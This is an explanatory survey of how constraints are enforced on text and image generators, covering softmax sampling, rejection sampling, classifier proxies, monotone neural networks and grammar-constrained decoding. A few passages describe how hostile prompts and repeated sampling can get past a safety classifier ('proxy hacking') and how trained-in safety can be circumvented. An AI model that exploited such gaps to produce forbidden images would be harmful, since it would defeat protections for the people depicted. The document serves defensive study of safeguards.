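# Enforcing semantic and arithmetic constraints on language and image generators

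## What it means to constrain a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Language models write text, and diffusion models, the usual technology behind image generators, make pictures. A constraint is a requirement, separate from those examples, that the output must meet. Engineers need constraints because a molecule that looks like known molecules may still be chemically impossible. Companies that offer chatbots and image generators need them because some realistic outputs are harmful.

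We use two constraints as running examples. The first is that whenever a text states the product of two whole numbers, the product is correct. If a model describes 47 boxes of 86 screws each, any total it gives must be 4,042 screws. The second is that an image generator never produces a sexualised image of a real person. The arithmetic constraint is quantitative, because a calculation settles whether an output obeys it. The image constraint is qualitative. Someone has to judge what the image depicts, whether the person exists, and what counts as "sexualised", which is partly a matter of legal definition.

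### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe generation as a loop. The network reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the loop starts again. For a token i with score sᵢ, softmax gives

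P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, controls how strongly the high scores dominate.

Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent. Suppose company policy forbids a denial at this point. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of a denial to about 0.1 percent, and raising it to 2 increases the chance to about 8 percent, but no temperature above zero eliminates it. The exponential of any number is positive, so softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

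Common samplers set some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Because they select tokens by rank, they can keep a wrong digit that the model ranks first and remove the right one if it ranks too low. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by always taking the top token, but a model that gets 47 × 86 wrong this way will get it wrong every time.

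The model chooses one token at a time, while a rule about a text usually concerns the whole sequence. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only twenty tokens, too many to check individually.

### How a diffusion model draws

Diffusion models start from the opposite end, with a complete canvas of random noise. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain the training as follows. A program takes a clean image from the data and mixes it with noise:

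noisy image = a · clean image + √(1 − a²) · noise

The number a runs from nearly 1, where the image is almost intact, down to nearly 0, where only noise remains. The network estimates the noise from the noisy image and the noise level. Its error is the squared difference between this estimate and the noise the program added.

To draw a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and runs the process backwards. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and adds a small amount of new random noise. The classic version takes about 1,000 steps, and later samplers need far fewer. In an image generator, the network also receives the user's prompt at every step, which steers its estimates.

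Early steps settle the overall layout of the image and late steps fill in detail. Lai and colleagues point out that even a perfect network can only predict the average of all clean images that fit a very noisy one, and this average is blurry. A checker that has to recognise a face therefore has little to go on until generation is well under way.

### Why the likely and the permitted come apart

Both kinds of model learn by bringing their own distribution of outputs close to the distribution of the data. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

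KL = average over the data of log( data(x) / model(x) )

If the model gives zero probability to a kind of output that appears in the data, the divergence is infinite because the fraction's denominator is zero. Minimising the divergence therefore forces the model, as Lai and colleagues put it, to assign probability wherever the data has any. A diffusion model's denoising error is, apart from the weighting of the steps, part of a bound on the same divergence. A model that closely fits web pages containing some wrong sums and some sexual images has to give some probability to both.

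Fioretto (2026) argues in *Course Overview and Taxonomy of Constraints*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Virginia, that even a training set of only valid examples does not ensure valid outputs, especially for novel designs or adversarial prompts. Valid outputs can be a small fraction of plausible ones. A model can fit the data very well on average and still put a noticeable share of its probability on invalid outputs, because the training objective measures average fit and has no term for the worst case. In *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize chatbot training because predicting the next token rewards text that is plausible as language, whether or not it is true.

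Plausibility and correctness overlap. A correct product probably appears in the data more often than any particular wrong one, so a good model will get most products right. Manduchi and colleagues cite evidence that the probabilities of larger language models track the truth of statements fairly well, although fine-tuning on human feedback tends to spoil the match. But even if a model got each product right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a document with a thousand products would contain at least one error 63 percent of the time.

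### Asking is not constraining

Writing a rule into the prompt often makes a model much more likely to follow it, but doesn't guarantee that the output will comply. In *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, a survey of the field, Gârbacea and Mei (2022) define a condition as a testable statement about a model's input and a constraint as a testable statement about its output. "Draw the actress fully clothed" is a condition, so somebody still has to test whether the resulting picture obeys it. In *Assured Autonomy*, which covers AI systems that route vehicles or balance power grids, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) say that prompts are not enforceable constraints.

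### One formula for the whole problem

Fioretto sets out what a constrained generator ought to do in a single formula. For an output x and a context c, such as the user's prompt,

target(x|c) = (1/Z) · p(x|c) · exp(−λφ(x,c)) · 1[x in C]

The left-hand side is the distribution the constrained generator should sample from. On the right, p(x|c) is the probability the trained model assigns to x without constraints. It reflects everything the model learned about what is plausible.

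The factor exp(−λφ(x,c)) expresses a soft constraint, a penalty that makes unwanted outputs less likely without ruling them out. The function φ scores how unwanted an output is, for example by rating its toxicity, and λ sets how heavily that score counts. An output with a score of zero keeps its full weight, and the weight of any other output shrinks as φ or λ grows.

The last factor expresses a hard constraint, a rule that every output must satisfy. It equals 1 for outputs in C, the set of outputs that satisfy the rule, and 0 for all others, so an output that breaks the rule has probability zero however plausible it looks.

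Z is the sum, over every possible output, of the product of the other three factors. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one again. When there is no soft penalty, Z is the probability that an output of the unconstrained model obeys the rule.

For example, a toy model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the rule permits only C and D. The output C is unrelated to the permitted set in the formula. The last column replaces the hard rule with a penalty, where φ = 1 for A and B, φ = 0 for C and D, and λ = 3.

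| Output | Trained model | With the hard rule | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (forbidden) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B (forbidden) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.06 |
| C (permitted) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| D (permitted) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Under the hard rule, Z is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.75 and 0.25. C stays three times as likely as D. A generator that always produced C would also obey the rule, but it would discard the model's relative probabilities for C and D. Under the penalty, forbidden outputs still make up 17 percent of the total probability. Raising λ to 10 reduces their share to about one in 5,500, but no finite λ reduces it to zero.

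The simplest way to sample from the target is rejection sampling, which draws outputs from the model, discards the forbidden ones and keeps the first permitted one. The accepted outputs follow the target distribution exactly. Each accepted output takes 1/Z draws on average, which is five here.

If Z is one in a million, the method is still correct, but it takes a million draws on average to get a permitted output, and there is a 37 percent chance that the first million draws will all fail. At one second per image, the average wait is more than eleven days. Fioretto warns that strict rules on large outputs can shrink Z exponentially, which is why so much of the research looks for ways to reach the permitted set without relying on chance.

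In *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025) study requirements such as that a set of numbers add up exactly to a given total. Across five image datasets and three scientific applications, they found that standard models "almost surely" break such rules, meaning with probability one. A continuous model that only approximates the data will always miss an exact total slightly, so rejection sampling never finishes.

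Z also depends on the prompt. For "a bowl of fruit", nearly every generated picture will satisfy the rule about sexualised images, so Z is close to 1. For a prompt designed to extract a forbidden picture, Z may be close to 0. If it is exactly 0, the formula has no solution and the only compliant behaviour is to return no picture. A system can therefore look almost perfect on ordinary prompts but may still fail on hostile ones.

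Nobody can compute Z for a realistic model, since it is a sum over all the outputs the model could produce. Many methods do without it. Z cancels in the ratio of two target probabilities, so in the toy case we can calculate that D is a third as likely as C from 0.05/0.15, without knowing that Z is 0.2. One family of algorithms, of which Metropolis–Hastings is the best known, moves from one candidate output to the next using only such ratios. Others follow the slope of the target distribution, where Z also drops out. Slopes fail at the edge of a hard permitted set, where the probability drops abruptly to zero, so a generator needs some other way to stay inside the set.

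### Single outputs and averages

Membership in the permitted set is decided for each output separately, but some requirements apply to the outputs as a whole. For example, no single portrait can break the rule that half of the portraits of surgeons should show women. Fioretto calls such rules distributional constraints and writes them as a bound on an average, for instance that the mean of some quantity g(x) must not exceed a threshold.

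Both running examples are rules that apply to each output separately. One false product breaks the arithmetic rule, and one violating picture breaks the image rule, however many other outputs comply. This is easy to overlook because evaluators almost always report averages. A violation rate of 0.1 percent would satisfy a rule that allows an average rate of up to 1 percent, but under a hard constraint each of those violations is a failure.

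### Exact checkers and learned proxies

A hard constraint is only as good as the test for membership in C. Some rules have an exact checker, a program that correctly decides whether any given output satisfies the rule. A compiler can check whether code compiles, and a calculator can check whether 47 × 86 is 4,042. But if a text says "forty-seven boxes, eighty-six to the box", a program has to recognise that as a multiplication before it can check the result, and it may get this step wrong even though the calculation is exact.

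No such program exists for sexualised images of real people. Developers instead use a trained classifier or scoring model as a proxy for the rule. Fioretto warns that the proxy may fail to capture the real requirement, particularly on material unlike its training data. A generator guided by the proxy may also produce forbidden outputs that the proxy wrongly scores well, which he calls proxy hacking.

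Repeated sampling is enough to cause proxy hacking, even without a sophisticated generator. Suppose that a hostile prompt produces a forbidden picture 99.9 percent of the time, and that a classifier passes every permitted picture and rejects 99 percent of the forbidden ones. If the system samples until the classifier passes a picture, about 91 percent of the pictures it delivers are forbidden, because the forbidden pictures that the classifier misses outnumber the permitted ones. Rejection sampling, which gives exact results with an exact checker, can therefore select for a proxy's errors.

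A hard constraint can therefore enforce only an approximation of the intended rule. For example, a developer can define C as the set of outputs that a classifier accepts, and enforce it without exception. Any proof about the resulting system then applies only to the classifier's verdicts, and how well those match the intended rule must be tested experimentally.

Dai and colleagues draw a different distinction, between semantic and structural constraints. Semantic constraints govern what an output contains or expresses, including attributes, labels, preferences and fairness. Structural constraints govern whether a plan is feasible, such as the requirement that a truck carry no more than its capacity or that the flow into a junction equal the flow out. They argue that much research on constraining diffusion models has concentrated on semantic rules, and that satisfying those rules does not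 make a system safe to operate. The picture rule is clearly semantic, while the product rule is closer to structural because it is an identity between numbers that either holds or fails.

Semantic rules tend to need proxies, while structural rules can usually be checked exactly. Some rules about content can also be checked exactly. For example, a one-line program can test the rule "The word *nude* must not appear in the text." The usual problem with such a rule is that it differs slightly from the rule one wanted to enforce.

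How a constraint can be enforced also depends on the type of output. An image is a grid of numbers that a program can adjust slightly, usually without visibly changing the picture. Text is made of discrete pieces. Changing 4,042 to 4,043 can turn a permitted sentence into a forbidden one, and there are no intermediate sentences through which an algorithm could gradually correct the error. Methods that correct images in small steps therefore do not carry over directly to text.

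### Where a rule can enter

Fioretto distinguishes four places: training, architecture, generation, and repair afterwards.

Rules applied during training change p itself. Developers select examples that obey the rule, add a penalty for violations to the training objective, or reward outputs that human raters prefer. If the training works, the model puts more of its probability on permitted outputs and Z rises towards 1. Fioretto lists several ways to account for output constraints during training, so Gârbacea and Mei were too pessimistic when they wrote in their survey that this could not be done at all. Training makes violations less likely but does not rule them out, because it only changes the scores, and softmax gives every token with a finite score a nonzero probability. Manduchi and colleagues describe the results of human-feedback training as soft constraints that users can circumvent,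 and conclude that hard ones are necessary.

Developers can enforce rules during generation by changing how a trained model samples, without changing the model itself. A language model can use constrained decoding, which blocks the tokens that would break a formal rule at each step. In a diffusion model, a soft method adds a push in the desired direction to each denoising step. Another option is projection, which replaces the half-finished image with the nearest point in the permitted set. Fioretto favours enforcing rules during generation because a developer can impose a new rule without retraining.

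Repair changes an output after it is complete. A program could recompute every product in a finished text and overwrite the wrong ones, but a later sentence may already have drawn a conclusion from a wrong figure. Projection can also be used for repair. A correct repair procedure always yields a permitted output, but a large repair may produce something that no longer resembles what the model would have generated. Fioretto advises spreading the repair over many generation steps so that each change stays small.

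The last and most demanding place to impose a rule is the architecture, where the designer builds the network so that no setting of its internal numbers can break the rule. In networks for molecules, for example, rotating the input rotates the output by construction, even before training. Fioretto notes that designers can hardly retrofit such properties to an existing large model. They also have to be able to express the rule in the network's structure. This is possible for monotonicity, the rule that raising a chosen input never lowers the output, but nobody knows how to do it for a rule against sexualised images.

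## Monotonicity: a rule that can be built into a network

A bank that uses a neural network to decide how much to lend may want a guarantee that raising an applicant's salary, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the loan. A function that obeys this rule is monotone in salary. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support as fields where regulation imposes monotonicity. The networks in these fields are much simpler than text or image generators. They take a list of numbers and return a single number, such as a loan amount or a risk score.

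Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a formal definition. Let S be the set of inputs the rule applies to. A function f is monotone in S if, for any two inputs x and x′,

x[i] ≤ x′[i] for every i in S, and x[k] = x′[k] for every other k, together imply f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If the output should fall as an input rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input and applies the same definition. The whole specification is therefore a list of inputs, each with a direction, and no word in it needs interpreting. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses a loan dataset with 28 inputs, five of which have a direction. The predicted chance of default must not fall as the number of bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rises, and it must not rise as credit score, length of employment or annual income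 rises.

A violation of this rule always consists of two inputs, which Sivaraman and colleagues call a counterexample pair, so a single loan offer cannot break it. The permitted set therefore contains whole functions, rather than texts as it does for the arithmetic rule. Anyone can check a suspected pair by running the network on both inputs, but there are infinitely many pairs to check.

Good training data does not guarantee that a network will be monotonic. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao describe a coffee-shop ranking model that preferred shops 30 km away to shops 20 km away, probably because the few examples at that range were noisy. Sivaraman and colleagues trained the best ordinary networks they could find on four standard datasets and looked for counterexample pairs, meaning two inputs whose predictions violate monotonicity. Up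 to half of the examples in the fuel-economy data belonged to such a pair, and on other data the share reached 98 percent. Soft constraints, which penalize violations during training, help only partly. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out that these penalties usually act on the examples in the dataset, so the rule can still fail on inputs unlike them.

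### Non-negative weights

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Consider a network with two such units. Let s be salary in tens of thousands of dollars, t the number of years in the current job, and the output a loan in thousands of dollars:

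h₁ = ReLU(s + t − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(2s − 8)

loan = 5 + 2h₁ + 3h₂

For an applicant who earns $40,000 and has two years in the job, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so the loan is $11,000. For an applicant who earns $60,000 and has the same two years in the job, h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 4, so the loan is $27,000.

No salary increase can lower this loan, because no weight is negative. Raising s cannot lower either weighted sum. ReLU never gives a smaller output for a larger input, so h₁ and h₂ cannot fall. The loan is computed by adding h₁ and h₂ with non-negative weights, so it cannot fall either. Biases can have any sign because they add the same amount whatever the salary. The same argument applies from each layer to the next, for any number of layers. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), a work on modelling materials, proves this by induction.

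Changing the sign of one weight is enough to break the rule. If the last weight is −3, the first applicant still gets $11,000, but the applicant with the higher salary gets $3,000.

Ordinary training would soon produce negative weights. Designers prevent this by letting training adjust an unrestricted number and using its square or absolute value as the weight. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses exponentials for the same purpose in a network that learns a curve for each connection. The network then satisfies the rule throughout training, even while its predictions are still poor.

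Inputs without a direction can have weights of any sign in the first layer, since the rule only compares applicants for whom those inputs are equal. In the later layers of a fully connected network, all weights must be non-negative, even if the designer wants to constrain only a few inputs. Narayan and Zhao object that this makes the network inflexible.

### From convex functions to all monotone functions

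In the example, for someone with two years in the job, each additional $10,000 of salary adds $2,000 to the loan for salaries between $10,000 and $40,000, and $8,000 above that. A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot produce the opposite pattern, in which additional salary counts for less and less. The slope of ReLU only increases, from 0 to 1, and adding such functions with non-negative weights or applying ReLU again cannot make the slope decrease. The network can therefore compute only convex functions, which are functions whose slope never decreases.

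*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) illustrates the limit with √x on the interval from 0 to 1. However large the network, its error is at least 1/8 somewhere. To see why, suppose a convex function stays within e of √x. It is at most e at x = 0 and at most 1 + e at x = 1. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so at x = 1/4 it is at most 1/4 + e. But √(1/4) is 1/2, so the function must also be at least 1/2 − e there. Both bounds can hold only if e is at least 1/8.

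One remedy is an activation that levels off at both ends. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of threshold units, which output either 0 or 1, with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired. Earlier constructions needed more layers as the number of inputs grew. Threshold units are hard to train because their slope is zero almost everywhere, so designers use smooth S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid instead. Sartor and colleagues note that these are also nearly flat at both ends, which can stall training, and that the resulting network can only produce bounded outputs.

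Sartor and colleagues' own remedy keeps ReLU but alternates it with its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which returns z if z is negative and zero otherwise. Because ReLU is flat on the left and its mirror image is flat on the right, applying one after the other, with suitable biases, gives a function that is 0 up to some point, rises in a straight line and then stays at 1. They prove that four layers with alternating activations can approximate any monotone function.

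They also found a way to allow negative weights. A layer of their network computes

W⁺ · σ(x) + W⁻ · σ(−x) + b

where σ is the activation, W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x rises, σ(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight turns that fall into a rise. Every term therefore moves in the right direction. On five benchmark datasets this design equalled or beat all the other monotone methods they compared. It classified 94 percent of heart-disease cases correctly, against 90 percent for the next best, but the margins on the other datasets were small.

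### Min-max networks and lattices

Mikulincer and Reichman describe another design, a network by Joseph Sill that computes groups of weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum of those maxima. Raising an input cannot lower any of the sums, so it cannot lower the maxima or their minimum. Taking a minimum also removes the restriction to convex functions. For example, min(5s, s + 16) rises by 5 for each unit of s up to s = 4 and by only 1 after that.

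Sill proved that such networks can approximate every monotone function, but Liu and colleagues report that the networks do not work well in practice. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a version in which a small monotone network processes each maximum before the final minimum.

Lattice models store the output at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. Narayan and Zhao work through a model with two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1: a rating r and the confidence c in the people who gave it. With four stored values, θ₁ to θ₄, the output is

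l(r, c) = (1 − r)(1 − c)θ₁ + (1 − r)cθ₂ + r(1 − c)θ₃ + rcθ₄

The slope in the direction of r is

(1 − c)(θ₃ − θ₁) + c(θ₄ − θ₂)

Since c lies between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of two differences. It is never negative as long as θ₃ ≥ θ₁ and θ₄ ≥ θ₂. Checking these two inequalities between stored numbers is therefore enough to guarantee monotonicity for every possible rating and confidence.

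The inequalities do not restrict the effect of confidence. With θ₁ = 0.3, θ₂ = 0.1, θ₃ = 0.6 and θ₄ = 0.9, greater confidence raises the score of a well-rated coffee shop and lowers the score of a badly rated one, while a better rating always raises the score. After each ordinary update during training, the program moves the stored values to the nearest ones that satisfy the inequalities, a step called projection.

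A lattice with two grid points per input needs 2ᵈ stored values for d inputs, more than a million for twenty. Narayan and Zhao therefore combine many small lattices, each handling a few inputs. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites the use of such lattices in production ranking systems. Lenders mostly use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Common software for these trees accepts a direction for each input and enforces it while building them. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) calls this the de facto standard in credit modelling.

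### Checking a network after training

Designers can also leave the weights unrestricted and check the finished network. Liu and colleagues do this for ReLU networks by searching for the smallest slope. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to an input depends only on which units are on, that is, which receive a positive sum. For the faulty loan network, with −3 as its last weight, the slope with respect to salary is 0 if both units are off, 2 if only h₁ is on, and 2 − 6 = −4 if both are on. It would be −6 with only h₂ on, but no applicant can produce that combination, because any salary above $40,000 also turns on h₁. The smallest possible slope is therefore −4, so the network fails the check.

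With 100 units there can be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Liu and colleagues represent each unit by a variable that is 0 or 1, and write linear inequalities that tie these variables to the inputs. This makes the search a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good commercial software exists. If the minimum slope is zero or more, the network is guaranteed to be monotonic over the whole range of inputs. The software can also stop early and return a lower bound on the slope, which is enough for the guarantee if the bound is not negative.

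Their training procedure penalises negative slopes at 1,024 random points in each step, then runs the check. If the network fails, the procedure multiplies the penalty by ten and trains it again. The penalty is a soft constraint, but the procedure accepts only a network that passes the check. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time, which is sufficient because a chain of monotone blocks is monotone. However, a deep network can fail this test and still be monotone as a whole.

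The check took less than four seconds for 100 units in the first layer, on a machine with 48 processor cores. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 integer variables. Inspecting plots of one input at a time can't replace the check, because it can miss violations. They trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida, with a penalty but no check. For one person in the data, the plots for each of the four conviction counts looked monotone, but changing several counts together revealed a violation.

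Certified networks can use combinations of weights that a sign restriction would exclude. In one of them, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from input to output had a negative product of weights. It is less clear whether this makes predictions more accurate. On COMPAS, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.8 percent for their network and 67.3 percent for one with the same structure and non-negative weights. Sartor and colleagues later obtained 69.3 percent with non-negative weights and sigmoid activations. The 67.3 percent result may therefore be due more to the convexity problem than to non-negative weights themselves.

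Sivaraman and colleagues look for counterexamples instead of slopes. They translate the network into logical formulas and use an automated solver to find, for each training example, the inputs that violate the rule most severely. They add these to the training data with corrected labels and train again. On average this removed 62 percent of the counterexamples on test data, so it does not guarantee monotonicity. When they used crime rate as the monotone input for predicting Boston house prices, the average squared error fell from 14.37 to 11.66. These error figures come from only three random splits of the data and vary by more than two points between splits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

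The method guarantees monotonicity by correcting each prediction as the network makes it. For each applicant, the solver searches all salaries up to the actual one, with the other inputs fixed, and returns the highest loan it finds. The faulty network would give the applicant with a $60,000 salary a loan of $3,000, but the solver finds a loan of $11,000 at a salary of $40,000 and returns that instead. A higher salary extends the range the solver searches, which cannot lower the maximum. The corrected function, called an envelope, is therefore monotone whatever the original network computes.

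This correction is a form of repair and needs no retraining. On the fuel-economy data it took a few seconds per prediction, while searching the entire network for the worst counterexample pair took 48 minutes. The corrected predictions were about as accurate as the original ones. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that the extra computing time is justified wherever a violation would cause safety, ethical or legal problems.

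### What limits the guarantee

Wurm proves that deciding whether an unrestricted ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. He had already proved the same for a broader class of rules in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025). If a network is not monotone, a single pair of inputs that violates the rule proves it quickly. But no known method can confirm that every monotone network is monotone without taking exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

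The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Wurm constructs a function g(z) that is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and positive somewhere if one does. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and considers ReLU(g(z) − t). As t rises, the output falls wherever g is positive and stays at zero everywhere else. A fast check for monotonicity would therefore also determine whether the formula can be satisfied, a problem for which no fast general method is known. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is at least as hard for networks with sigmoid activations.

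The result concerns arbitrary networks, so it does not affect designs that are monotone by construction. To check such a network, a program only has to read the signs of its weights. Wurm describes this as replacing a co-NP-complete check with a "syntactic invariant", a property visible in how the network is written.

Requiring non-negative weights can mean that a much larger network is needed. Mikulincer and Reichman found a monotone function that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate with a moderate number of units, while any threshold network with non-negative weights needs a number that grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs. Negative weights can be useful in intermediate steps even if the final result is monotone. The function comes from the theory of logical circuits, and the benchmark results above suggest that ordinary prediction tasks seldom need anything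 close to this many extra units.

It can also be hard to decide which relations should be monotone. Liu and colleagues require the risk score in COMPAS to rise with prior convictions, and the predicted probability of chest disease to rise with age and the number of follow-up examinations. Some of these requirements could be disputed, because convictions may partly reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, and many follow-up examinations may mean that doctors are monitoring a patient who has recovered. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that people may demand monotonicity where it should not hold, and that a monotone model can still reproduce the biases of the original model.

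The rule is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies only when all other inputs stay the same. In the original loan network, suppose the applicant with $40,000 and two years in the job moves to a new employer who pays $42,000. Salary rises, but the years in the job drop to zero, and the loan falls from $11,000 to $8,600. This does not break the rule, because salary was not the only input that changed.

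### Why monotonicity is tractable

People may disagree about which inputs belong on the list, but once the list is written, they can tell exactly what the network will do. The rule refers only to named variables that the network receives as numbers, so it doesn't depend on a program recognising salary in a photograph or working out what a sentence means.

Adding two monotone functions, or feeding one into another, also produces a monotone function, so designers can prove the rule for small parts and then assemble them. This doesn't work for correct multiplication, because if two networks each return the correct product of two numbers, their sum returns twice the product. Narayan and Zhao caution that even some rules closely related to monotonicity, such as requiring a rating to count for more when confidence is high, are difficult to track through a deep model.

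Because the parts combine in this way, designers can express monotonicity as a condition on the weights, such as a required sign or an inequality between stored values. In some designs the condition is stricter than necessary, but it can be enforced during training without checking the network's outputs.

The resulting proof covers every input, including those a hostile user chooses. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which someone worsens a feature of a product to get a higher predicted price. This attack cannot work against a monotone network. The proof does not protect against an applicant who overstates a salary, because the rule requires the loan to stay the same or rise when the salary rises.

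A text generator has no obvious equivalent, because sentences have no natural order from lower to higher. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, made some of a language model's internal layers monotone but left its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, unrestricted. The success rate of adversarial attacks fell from about 69 to 19 percent, and the quality of summaries fell slightly. This improvement is an experimental result. The design does not guarantee anything about what the model writes, because it orders numbers inside the monotone layers, and those numbers have no fixed connection to whether a text is harmful.

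The table compares monotonicity with three rules for generators. JSON is a standard format for exchanging data between programs.

| Rule | Can it be stated as an exact test? | Can it be imposed on every output? |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Yes, as a comparison of two outputs | Yes, through the weights |
| Valid JSON | Yes, a program can check the grammar | Yes, by blocking tokens that break the grammar and making sure the text is complete |
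| Correct arithmetic | Yes, once a program has identified the calculation | Yes, if a calculator supplies the result; a trained network can miscalculate |
| No sexualised image of a real person | No, people disagree about what is sexual | Only by returning no images; a filter can enforce a classifier's verdict, which may be wrong |

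## Blocking forbidden outputs as a language model writes

Designers of monotone networks write the rule down before training. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, want every machine-learning project to start this way. Developers would state the requirements first, collect data and choose a model with them in view, and revise the list when they find mistakes. Accuracy would be one requirement among several. In *Can Requirements Make Machine Learning Safer?*, Giunchiglia (2026) extends the proposal to generators, arguing that logical requirements can define a space of safe outputs and that developers can compile them into the network so that its outputs are "compliant by design".

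One argument for enforcing constraints is that even accurate models often break them otherwise. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a test in which six leading models labeled each object in a set of traffic videos, choosing from 41 labels. The labels were subject to 243 logical rules about which ones can occur together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every confidence threshold, at least 89 percent of the predictions broke a rule, and so did some of the labels in the training data.

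They also trained models to predict a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one to ten years. This risk can't fall as the period gets longer, a rule called monotonicity in time. Neural networks and boosted trees broke the rule for more than 99 percent of patients, while logistic regression and random forests broke it for about 20 percent. Random forests broke it least often but were also the least accurate at five years, so choosing the most accurate model would not have solved the problem.

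*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) presents a "constraint layer" for programs that generate synthetic tables, which defines the output space in Giunchiglia's sense. The layer goes through the columns in order, computes the range the rules permit for each one given the columns already settled, and moves any value outside that range to the nearer end. For example, if a row's maximum must be at least its minimum, and the generator proposes a minimum of 7 and a maximum of 5, the layer changes the 5 to 7. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025), the first version handled linear inequalities. A later one also handles conditional rules, such as "if two columns add up to more than 10, the difference between two others must be below 5".

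Text has no nearest permitted value to move to, so constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens instead.

### From a grammar to a list of allowed tokens

A formal grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language, such as the language of valid JSON. A schema narrows the language by fixing the field names and the type of each value. Before generation starts, a program can compile the schema into a finite-state machine, which reads text piece by piece and moves between a fixed number of states. Each state has a list of permitted continuations. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) cites the software library Outlines as an example of this design. Programming languages allow brackets inside brackets to any depth, so they need a parser that also tracks which brackets are still open.

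In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the unfinished text before each step and returns the tokens that may come next. A token is on the list only if some valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token. The sampler then computes

new P(t) = P(t)/α for an allowed token t, and 0 for every other token

where α is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, name this quantity the feasible mass.

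The table traces a short example with invented probabilities. The prompt is a question about the total number of screws in 47 boxes of 86 screws each, and the schema requires an object whose only field, total, holds a whole number. For simplicity, each number counts as one token, as does the field name with its punctuation, and the grammar permits no spaces.

| Text so far | Model's main candidates | Allowed | After blocking |
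|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.80, `There` 0.15, `{` 0.02 | `{` | `{` 1 |
| `{` | `"total":` 0.70, `"answer":` 0.30 | `"total":` | `"total":` 1 |
| `{"total":` | `4042` 0.45, `about` 0.40, `4024` 0.05 | any whole number | `4042` 0.90, `4024` 0.10 |
| `{"total":4042` | `}` 0.70, `screws` 0.30 | `}` or more digits | `}` 1 |
| `{"total":4042}` | a new line 0.60, end of text 0.40 | end of text | end of text 1 |

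Without blocking, the model would almost certainly have answered with a sentence. Blocking raises the probability of the opening brace from 2 percent to 100 percent. In the third row, the feasible probabilities sum to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so blocking doubles both. The schema requires only a whole number, so the wrong total, 4024, still has a probability of 0.1.

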